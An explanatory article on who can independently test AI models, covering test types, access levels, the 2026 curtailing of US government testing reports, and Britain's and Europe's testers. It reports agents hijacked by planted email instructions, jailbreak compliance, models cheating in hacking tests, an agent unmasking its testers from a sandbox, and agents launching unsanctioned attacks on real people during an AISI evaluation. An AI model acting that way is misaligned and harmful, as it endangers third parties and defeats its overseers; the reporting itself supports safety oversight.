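# Who can independently test AI models when public testing is withdrawn

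## What testing an AI model involves and what makes a tester independent

Third-party AI testing is the examination of an artificial intelligence model by people who neither built it nor are buying it. Most of the models tested are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and "agents" that write software, browse the web and send email for users. Such a model consists of weights, billions of numbers set during training. Nobody can yet tell everything a model will do by inspecting its weights, so testers have to run it and observe what it does. Developers test their own models, and government institutes, non-profit groups, academics and journalists also test them. The question of which of these testers could act as referee became more pressing in 2026, when the United States government's testing centre stopped publishing its findings. A referee here means a body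 whose findings all sides of a dispute will accept because none of them controls it.

### Evaluations, benchmarks, red-teaming and audits

People in the field use these words loosely. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the US digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, Bogen (2025) argued that this leaves people expecting different things from the same exercise. To see how the terms differ, suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers medical questions.

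An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do under stated conditions. A tester might write descriptions of 200 patients, half of whom need an ambulance, and count how often a chatbot tells the patients who need one to call for it. The result depends a good deal on conditions such as how the tester words the request, whether the chatbot may search the web, and how long it may reason before answering. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, warned in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that testers learn little from a poorly suited prompt about what a model could do with a better one. A second language model often marks the answers, and the guide advises testers to check a sample of its marks against a human's.

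A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, so that many testers can run it on many models. Some writers call any single evaluation a benchmark. For the medical chatbot, it might be a published set of licensing-exam questions, on which a score of 91% can be compared with a rival's 88%. But if the published questions got into the training data, the score partly measures memory. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, deals with this by keeping some tasks entirely private and checking whether models do suspiciously worse on them than on the others.

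Red-teaming is deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. For example, a tester might tell a chatbot that she is a nurse, then that she is writing a novel, then split one alarming request into six harmless-looking ones, until the chatbot names a lethal dose of a common painkiller. Bogen points out that red-teaming can serve two different purposes. A company needs a broad mix of people, free to test as they like, to discover harms that nobody foresaw, but it may do better with a few specialists and a protocol when checking whether a particular safeguard holds. In either case, one success proves that a fault exists, while a failure shows only that these testers did not find one in the time they had.

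An audit checks a developer's claims, models or practices against a stated standard. Suppose the company has promised to test every new version of the chatbot on emergencies and to hold back any version that misses more than two in a hundred. An auditor would ask for the test records, rerun a sample of the tests and interview whoever approved the last release. Even if the chatbot were excellent, the company would fail the audit if it had never run the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors of the leading developers use non-public information both to verify what a company says about safety and security and to measure its systems and practices against outside standards.

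Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubts that one organisation should both generate facts and analyse evidence that a company supplies, because the tasks need different skills. The US government's centre did the first when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek. The non-profit evaluator METR did the second when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Buck is probably right about the skills, but a reviewer who cannot generate any facts has to trust the company's, which is why Brundage and colleagues would have auditors repeat some of the company's own tests.

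### Levels of access

A tester's access limits what they can find out. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into black-box (sending inputs and reading outputs), grey-box (a partial view of the internals) and white-box (a full view). Testers may also have access to records and people.

The lowest level of access is a customer's account, which lets a tester see how the product behaves towards an ordinary user. Developers sometimes give testers more access than any customer has, by turning off the safety filters or providing a "helpful-only" version of the model that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers can then examine what the model could do for somebody who got past the safeguards.

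A tester with fine-tuning rights can train the model further on examples they choose. They can then test what a determined user could bring out with some extra training. Refusals can hide an ability that the model still has, and fine-tuning often removes those refusals. Some developers sell fine-tuning to customers, so the public sometimes has this level of access too.

Next is the model's unfiltered reasoning, the working that many models write out before they answer and that customers often see only in summary. The full text helps a tester investigate why the model answered as it did. If a chatbot does badly on questions about dangerous pathogens, it may lack the knowledge or decline to use it, and a tester can't tell which from the score alone. The reasoning may also include a remark that the question looks like a test. The International Network cautions that the absence of such a remark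 is inconclusive, since a model may react to a test without mentioning it.

Access to the weights lets a tester look for abilities or tendencies that no prompt has yet revealed. The tester can read and change the intermediate values inside the model as it runs. Even partial access helps. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to some question once in 10,000 tries, a tester with only an account must ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it once (1 − 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.95). A tester who can read the probability that the model assigns to each successive word can calculate how likely a particular dangerous answer is without having to see it.

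Testers with access to internal records and staff can check whether the company ran the tests it says it ran, whether anyone overruled a warning, and whether it has a more capable model that it has shown to nobody. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit might offer, and the first two show what this access adds. A first-level audit costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. A team spends a few weeks with the model and a few documents, takes the company's statements largely at face value, and can report that it found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability. A second-level audit might cost $1 million or more. Auditors spend months with logs, decision records and staff, and can confirm that the company followed its own release rule in the case they examined, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

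The levels run roughly from what a developer gives up easily to what it guards most closely, but a higher level does not always include the lower ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and study its weights without learning how its makers decided to release it. An auditor who sees only the records may never discover that the tests in them were poor. Authors also use the labels differently. Charnock and colleagues classify unfiltered reasoning as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues classify it as grey-box. A report that claims "grey-box access" is therefore worth reading closely to see what the tester could access.

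### Testing before release and after

A deployed model is one that customers or the public already use. Outsiders can test it without asking for early access, for as long as they like, and with the same filters and tools that users get. However, the filters may hide what the underlying model can do, and limits on how many questions an account may send can leave a tester with too few answers for sound statistics. People are also already using the model by the time a tester finds a problem.

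Testing before release can prevent that, but it requires the developer's permission and has to fit the developer's timetable. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, the outside testers of two Anthropic models released in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got about a week. In three weeks or less, a team can usually run its existing tests but lacks the time to build new ones or repeat those that went wrong. With a longer window, however, the version tested may differ from the one the public gets, because developers keep altering a model until they release it.

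A model can also change after release. A commercial chatbot runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can retrain the model, rewrite the hidden instructions that precede every conversation, tighten a filter, or send easy questions to a smaller model, all without changing the name on the screen. It may also store the weights at lower precision to save money, which can make the answers slightly worse. These changes need not involve bad intent, and some are accidental. The International Network notes that the provider's bugs and configuration changes can alter a model's behaviour in ways that overall scores hardly show. It tells testers to record the version, provider and settings, and to compare their results with published ones before trusting them. Brundage and colleagues go further and suggest that every audit finding should state the conditions it rests on and lapse when those conditions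 change, because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A downloaded open-weight model is the exception, because the copy on a tester's own machine stays the same.

### Five parts of independence

In a keynote that Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarises, Rumman Chowdhury of the testing group Humane Intelligence described the standard practice as one in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Hiring an outsider changes this less than one might think. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, counts among the uses of outside testers that they add expertise or extra hands during busy periods. That is useful work, and it is a contractor's work. Whether an outsider is also independent depends on the answers to five questions:

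1. Who pays? A tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to soften the report, even if the fee does not depend on the result.
2. Who picks the tester? A company that may choose among testers can choose a lenient one.
3. Who grants access? Whoever grants it can grant less next time.
4. Who controls publication? A finding that the company can suppress, edit or delay gives outsiders little to rely on.
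5. Does a finding oblige anyone to act? A damning report may lead to a recall, or to nothing at all.

A tester can be independent of a vendor in some respects but not others. Bogen compares two audits of hiring software. HireVue hired an auditing firm, required readers to accept a legal agreement to see the report, and did not make clear how much say it had over the wording. Its competitor pymetrics paid a university through a research grant before the results were known, and signed a contract that barred it from editing the findings except to protect proprietary information. Both vendors paid for the audits and granted access, but pymetrics gave up control of publication. Other scholars still criticised the pymetrics arrangement for an apparent conflict of interest.

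SecureBio works on similar terms with AI developers. It accepts money to cover the costs of some assessments but not others, and discloses which. Developers can mark confidential business information for redaction, but not unfavourable results. SecureBio still depends on them for access before release. On the fifth question, a requirement to commission a test does not oblige anyone to act on the results. A New York City law passed in 2021 requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes the law as too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

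Crash tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American non-profit, and yearly audits of listed companies' accounts are two older kinds of testing that combine the five parts in different ways.

| | Crash test | Financial audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Car insurers | The company under audit |
| Who picks the tester | The insurers, who set up the institute; carmakers have no say | The company, through a committee of its board |
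| Who grants access | Usually nobody: the institute buys the car from a dealer | The company, which breaks the law if it misleads the auditor |
| Who controls publication | The institute | The auditor writes the opinion, and the company must publish it with its accounts |
| Does a finding oblige anyone to act | No, though buyers and carmakers often respond | In part: regulators can reject accounts that lack a clean opinion |

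The crash test does well on the first four questions because the thing under test is for sale and stays the same after purchase. It doesn't reveal what the carmaker knew or what its own tests had found. (Binding safety standards are separate, and the US government can order a recall under them.) A financial auditor sees inside the company, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. According to Brundage and colleagues, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting. Enron's collapse in 2001 led to Arthur Andersen's collapse too, and Congress then created a board to inspect auditors. Someone who tests a chatbot from a customer's account is in roughly the same position as the crash-test institute, except that the AI company can change the chatbot after selling access to it.

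### The five candidates

Proposals for who should test AI models range from a government body that approves them before release to outside assessors who work inside the companies. There are five main kinds of candidate. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026, test advanced models as a public function. Non-profit evaluators such as METR test models and review companies' evidence under agreements with the developers, sometimes from inside the company. Licensed private auditors, which California's SB 813 calls independent verification organisations, would check AI systems with a state's approval. Developers already test their own models and publish the results in documents called system cards. Anyone else, including citizens, researchers and journalists, can test models through a customer account or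 use models with open weights.

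## How public testing was cut back in 2026, and the security argument for secrecy

Until the summer of 2026, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, published detailed reports on AI models. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

### What CAISI used to publish

On 30 September 2025 CAISI released an evaluation of three models by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models' weights. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI compared the DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies.

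The results could be useful to a business thinking of building on DeepSeek. If it wants an agent to read and answer customers' emails, somebody may send an email containing instructions to the agent, such as an order to forward the company's passwords. Testers call this hijacking. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those running on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

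Readers could check some of the report by rerunning the public benchmarks, since DeepSeek's weights were free and the American models were also available. They could also compare the numbers with the press release, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". The security results support a warning about DeepSeek, but "dominates" is a strong word for the lead in ability. In software engineering and hacking, where the gap was widest, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

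CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar work, though that figure depends on the American model chosen and on prices at the time. In a report on the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) picked the comparison model by a stated rule and found DeepSeek cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. So the centre was willing to publish a result that did not suit its earlier headline.

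The V4 report also shows what an outside check adds to a developer's own figures. CAISI assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and calculates the chance that the model solves the task as σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Fitting this formula to all the results gives each model one score, on a scale where a 400-point lead means about ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28. The 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 has a 50% chance of solving.

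V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier according to DeepSeek's own figures, but level with one released eight months earlier according to CAISI's. Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. V4 scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, against 79% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It scored 44% against Opus 4.6's 60% on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI had kept private. CAISI said it had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reran one of DeepSeek's published tests to make sure it had set the model up properly.

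These reports were about Chinese models and included American ones mainly for comparison. In a report on another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found that the model's answers agreed with Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese but 7% in English. A White House policy document, America's AI Action Plan, had directed the centre to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, which may explain why the halt in 2026 was only partial.

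### The American cutback

In April 2026 the centre hired a director who lost the job within days, according to an Associated Press investigation that ABC News ran on 8 November as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Chris Fall took over. At about the same time, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the centre. The source for the invitation is an unnamed Commerce Department official, cited by the news site The Information and in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). If the official is right, the White House was involved in running CAISI before anyone told it to stop publishing.

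On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. According to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), its main request is that developers voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them. The order also directs the Treasury Secretary and the heads of two security agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. One of these agencies is the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and its director decides when it is appropriate to share the results with developers and researchers.

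A week later The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. According to a summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (2026), the centre would probably keep testing models and working with other agencies, and some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, which neither confirms nor denies the instruction.

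Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. The letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites the executive order itself for the classified process, but for the halt it cites only the Journal. Budd asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". (The Associated Press dates the first questions from Congress to August, so Budd was early.)

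Then, in July, CAISI published two more reports. The first, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), runs to 21 pages and gives error bars and scores for three leading American models, which it names. The second, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was written with Britain's AISI and came out six days later, on 23 July. It compares a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot with the best American models but doesn't name them. Perhaps the pause never covered Chinese models, or perhaps officials applied it loosely at first and then tightened it. By November the Associated Press was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

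Fall resigned between the two reports. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the departure became official on 20 July. The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary testing framework that the June order called for. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the tests concern hacking ability. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that the White House had not disclosed the document, what the tests measure, or when companies would start using the framework. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished. That month Trump asked the companies to police themselves.

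By then the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public demand government records. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported the suit on 3 September. The suit led to an agreement later that month, but the administration then declined to produce key documents. The Information saw the letter of refusal from Cairncross's office and described it in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, so the evidence for the refusal is stronger than the evidence for the June instruction.

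By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 12 October Reuters relayed another story from The Information, that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. An unnamed White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason. In November the Associated Press (AP) reported a similar but weaker claim from two former officials, who said the White House had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI, and the AP story doesn't establish whether the three officials moved.

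### Britain's access to American models

AISI had usually tested leading American models before their release. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later the news site Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026) summarised the story in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* and asked both companies to confirm it, but neither had answered by publication.

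Politico's sources were again unnamed, but one of them, a senior US official, defended the request: "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". This fits the June order, which puts Washington first and "other partners" up to 30 days later. The official argued that the US should come first, without identifying anything that Britain might leak or misuse.

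AISI could still buy an account once the models were on sale, like anybody else. But it stood to lose the chance to test them before release, and perhaps also access to versions with safety filters turned off.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. In Reuters' account, published by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Newspapers reported both the request and its reversal without anyone confirming either on the record. If the reports are right, one White House office can withdraw a foreign government's early access to American models and restore it within three weeks.

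### The case for secrecy

The officials who wanted secrecy in June worried that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic shared part of this worry, and had at first given Mythos only to a limited group of organisations so that they could look for security flaws. Within days of the Journal's story, the government put export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national-security grounds. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Anthropic then switched both models off for every customer. A government that restricts a model's export on security grounds has an obvious reason not to publish details of the model's capabilities.

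The July reports show what such a table can reveal to attackers. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, and nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them. Four days before that date, UK AISI and CAISI publicly reported that K3 had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and that its safeguards had not stopped it from trying. Someone who wanted to extort money from a small firm could learn from this that a free download might carry out much of an attack without a jailbreak.

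An attacker could learn from the GLM-5.2 report how to phrase a request. The model refused most requests with a plainly malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which testers asked it to turn known software flaws into working attacks without stating such a purpose.

A hostile state can learn other things from published scores. CAISI tested American models with their outer safety filters disabled, which no ordinary customer can do, so its scores described abilities that a foreign intelligence service could not measure from an account. They also showed which American model would be most worth stealing. Foreign developers could also see where their own models lagged. ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control of the target on 20 tasks on average, while Moonshot's K3 never did,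 so Moonshot could aim its next round of training at that gap.

A classified process might require even more secrecy. If the NSA built a test from undisclosed software flaws it knew about, publishing the tasks would reveal those flaws to attackers. Publishing even a score might give clues to what the agency knows. And since developers take part voluntarily, they may share less if they expect a weakness in an unreleased model to be made public before they have fixed it.

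A government that wrongly withholds a report can also publish it later, but it can't take back a report it should have kept secret. Budd wanted CAISI's work published but still accepted much of this argument. In the letter, he agreed that the NSA's expertise is critical and warned about foreign theft of American technology.

### What secrecy costs

Attackers can run tests too. K3's weights were about to become public, ExploitBench was already public, and the jailbreaks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 came from public sources. With a few days' work, a state hacking unit could find out most of what the July reports contained about the Chinese models, but a hospital choosing help-desk software probably could not. Secrecy about a model that anyone can use therefore keeps more from defenders than from capable attackers, though it may still slow down less skilled ones. This objection to secrecy is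 much weaker for unreleased models and for scores measured with the filters off, where the government knows things that others can't easily learn.

Secrecy also prevents people who had no part in a test from checking it for mistakes, as is normal in science. Small choices in how a test is run can change the results. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI disclosed that the model scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that the developer supplied, and that CAISI's own scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in set-up.

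Readers can also spot discrepancies between published reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% (±0.9) on ExploitBench in the 17 July report and 24% in the 23 July report. The difference may have an ordinary explanation, such as a second run with different settings, but anyone with both reports can ask about it. If the reports were classified, only the people who wrote them and their superiors would be likely to notice. An undetected error could then delay a harmless model or allow the release of a dangerous one.

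Part of the worry is about the centre's superiors, and the Associated Press described critics who fear that someone could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. In June, *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, had argued that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests and its gutting of agencies undermined trust in its oversight of AI. Other people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both groups may be right, since a better-funded tester could do better tests and still face more pressure over what to report. Publishing results gives staff some protection from that pressure, because nobody can quietly change a number that outsiders already have.

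None of the security arguments is a very good reason to keep the whole August framework secret. A score may help an attacker, but knowing which models the framework covers and what follows a bad result would help much less. An exact threshold might tempt a developer to keep a model's score just under it, but the developers who take part will presumably have to know much of the framework anyway. The administration could black out any passages that need protection and release the rest.

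### Delays, redactions and bare verdicts

As a compromise, security researchers who find a flaw in software have long told the maker first and published after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not the maker has fixed it. This could work well for a commercial chatbot, since the company can repair a filter in the meantime. It helps less with open-weight models, because nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded, and a delay only gives possible victims time to strengthen their own systems.

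Delay also does more harm in AI than in most software. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published the results on 17 July. With a 90-day wait, they would have come out in October. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but Kimi K3 overtook it at hacking before the end of July, so by October the finding would have been mostly of historical interest. A shorter wait would be better, but it has to end on a date set in advance. The Journal reported that the June pause was to last while the government put the order into effect, which could take almost any length of time.

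Testers can also publish results and hold back the tests. Of the possible compromises, this one seems to give up the least, and it also keeps the tasks out of training data. CAISI did this with PortBench in its reports on DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. The GLM-5.2 report also described a set of 30 malicious hacking requests without printing them. CAISI ran public benchmarks alongside the private ones, and if outsiders rerun the public ones and get the same numbers, they have some reason to believe the private results. In July 2026 NIST opened a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which also grades models on data it keeps private (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

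Withholding the names of models is harder to justify. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the unnamed American models. Six days earlier, the best named model on ExploitBench, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had scored 57.2%. Even if the set-up had changed somewhat, a foreign analyst could guess that the unnamed models were newer and considerably better at hacking. But a bank could not find out which of its suppliers' products had this ability.

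A third possibility is to publish the verdict and restrict the supporting detail. A joint congressional report on Chinese AI models, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released in November, has public findings and recommendations and a classified annex. Readers can judge the public reasoning but have to take the annex on trust, which is easier if someone who didn't write it can read it and object. For CAISI's tests, that reader could be a congressional committee, outside scientists with security clearances, or AISI. AISI co-signed the Kimi K3 results with CAISI two months before Washington reportedly asked American companies to withhold their new models from AISI.

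If CAISSI announced that a new model had passed, the public would not know what it had to do to pass, because the framework is still secret. The centre's partners publish some tests. In October the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes as the first from the company's partnership with the centre. Outside testers can learn from it how one company would measure the danger, but not what the government has found or which results it would consider too dangerous.

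## The case for a government referee

After the White House reportedly halted CAISI's reports in June 2026, many campaigners asked for more government testing. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, wrote to US Senate leaders together with at least 17 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. They wanted the government, rather than AI companies, to set binding safety standards for advanced models, and independent audits to be compulsory. They complained that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

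The letter leaves open who would do the auditing. Some people go further and argue that the state should test the models itself, because it has powers that private testers lack.

### What a state can do that other testers can't

With the right law, a government could compel a company to give it access to a model. Suppose a company finishes a model in March and lets only its own staff use it until September. Outsiders can't buy an account, so they can test the model only if the company agrees. The government could demand access in March and fine the company for refusing. The campaigners also asked for tests before a company starts using a model internally.

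A state also has classified knowledge. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model would help a beginner engineer a dangerous pathogen, where testers might want classified data on existing pathogens. Private firms find it hard to do much work with such material and cannot access the most sensitive of it. But Thurnherr and colleagues warn against exaggerating this advantage, since many biological tests only measure how well a model explains or troubleshoots laboratory methods, and these tests require no security clearance.

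Public tests of hacking ability are becoming too easy for the best models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, where no named model in CAISI's July reports had reached 60%, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. A test on which the best model gets full marks can't show how much better the next one is. An intelligence agency that knows of undisclosed software flaws could set a harder test, but so could a private security firm that finds its own.

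Most testers can only report a danger, but a state can order a company to hold back a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which CAISI would have to test models before release but could not block them, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. If CAISI had 30 days for a test that takes 45, the developer could release the model before the test was finished. The institute concludes that such a rule binds developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. It also notes that there are only about five leading developers, so government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch.

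The US government can already stop some models without a law written for that purpose, as it did in June with export controls on Anthropic's models. In a commentary on a draft AI bill, the Institute for Law & AI criticised a government response that relied on powers "not designed with anything like frontier AI systems in mind" and gave the company no due process. A statute could protect developers as well as the public by setting out what evidence the government needs before it stops a model and how a company can appeal.

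The last argument is that voters can influence a government tester. People who think it is too lax can vote for someone who promises to change it, which they can't do with a non-profit or an auditing firm. "No industry gets to police itself," said the Democratic congresswoman Sara Jacobs in a statement (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Thurnherr and colleagues cite a study of nine auditing regimes in other industries, which found that public bodies, or private ones appointed by the public authorities, tend to be more involved where risks are high and information is sensitive. This shows what governments usually do, which is weaker evidence than showing that it works. The study also found that too much public involvement can make a regime less efficient.

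### What Britain's AISI does

Britain's AISI began work in November 2023 and had tested over 30 advanced models by December 2025. Until then, it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, as it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of trends across those two years of tests. In 2026 AISI published something most weeks, and the list of posts on its website gives a good idea of what a working public tester finds out.

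In the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. AISI also tracks how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In July, it estimated that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A company planning its defences can use these figures to estimate roughly when anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as today's best closed models.

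AISI also studies how tests go wrong. It found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. In another experiment, it put an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and tried to hide who owned the sandbox. The agent still worked out AISI's name and identified one of the people running the experiment. AISI releases some of its software, including a widely used testing toolkit called Inspect, so other testers can use its methods or look for faults in them.

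AISI has written most candidly about an evaluation that went wrong. From 25 to 28 July 2026, it ran AI agents on two hacking challenges. AISI explains in its *Incident Report* that it deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled, to find out what they could do if misused. Across 122 attempts, AISI found 19 instances of the agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of which targeted real people and organisations. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the details from AISI's technical paper on his blog.

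In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge with a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that the intended target relies on. It opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to win over the maintainer of an open-source project. None of the agents' attempts succeeded, and AISI knows of no harm. AISI could not tell to what extent the model understood that the people were real. A table of how many challenges each model solved would probably not have shown any of this, because a failed attack on a stranger and an ordinary wrong answer both count as failures.

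AISI then based a test on the accident. On 28 September it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. In October it described how it had tightened security around its own tests, and examined why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. The episode is embarrassing for a body that exists to prevent such things, and it shows that government testers can create risks too, but AISI reported its own failure and included figures.

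It's harder to say what effect the tests had on the developers. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and six days later added a warning that an absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting. AISI's post came out almost three weeks after that, so it can't have prompted the change, although AISI may have passed on its results privately. There is clearer evidence from September 2025, when Anthropic said that a jailbreak found by the British and American government testers had led it to restructure part of its safeguards. The cooperation was voluntary, as AISI said at the time. AISI can persuade developers to fix faults, but it has no power to make them.

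Money explains some of the difference between the British and American centres. The US centre, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. That puts AISI's budget at about $80 million, though some of it pays for research grants rather than tests. If CAISI divided its entire budget among the five or so leading American developers, it could spend about $2 million a year on each. That might pay for one or two of the deeper audits that Brundage and colleagues price at $1 million or more, with nothing left for testing Chinese models. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

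A small budget can also make models look safer than they are. AISI found that agents' measured ability changed when it raised the cap on how much computing they could use. An agent that fails a hacking task in an afternoon might succeed if it could keep trying for a week, and a criminal gang or a foreign state might well pay for a week of computing. If CAISSI can afford only an afternoon of it, it may report in good faith that the model cannot do the task.

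### Europe's power to demand access

The European Union has given its tester the legal power that AISI lacks. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to evaluate a general-purpose model when it suspects that the developer is breaking the Act and the documents it has received don't settle the matter. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a "systemic risk", roughly a danger from the most capable models that could affect people across the Union. It can request access through the kind of connection that customers' software uses, or by other technical means, including the source code, and it can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

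Article 68 sets up a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers, and Article 90 lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level. Suppose several panel members find that a chatbot on sale in Europe reliably helps users plan an attack on a water system. The panel sends the office an alert explaining its reasons. The office may then open an investigation, set a deadline for the developer to provide access, and run its own tests. If the tests confirm the danger, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

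The provisions on the panel have applied since August 2025. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026. Under the Act's timetable, the powers to send alerts, demand access and impose fines on these developers apply from 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether the panel has sent an alert or the AI Office has demanded access since then.

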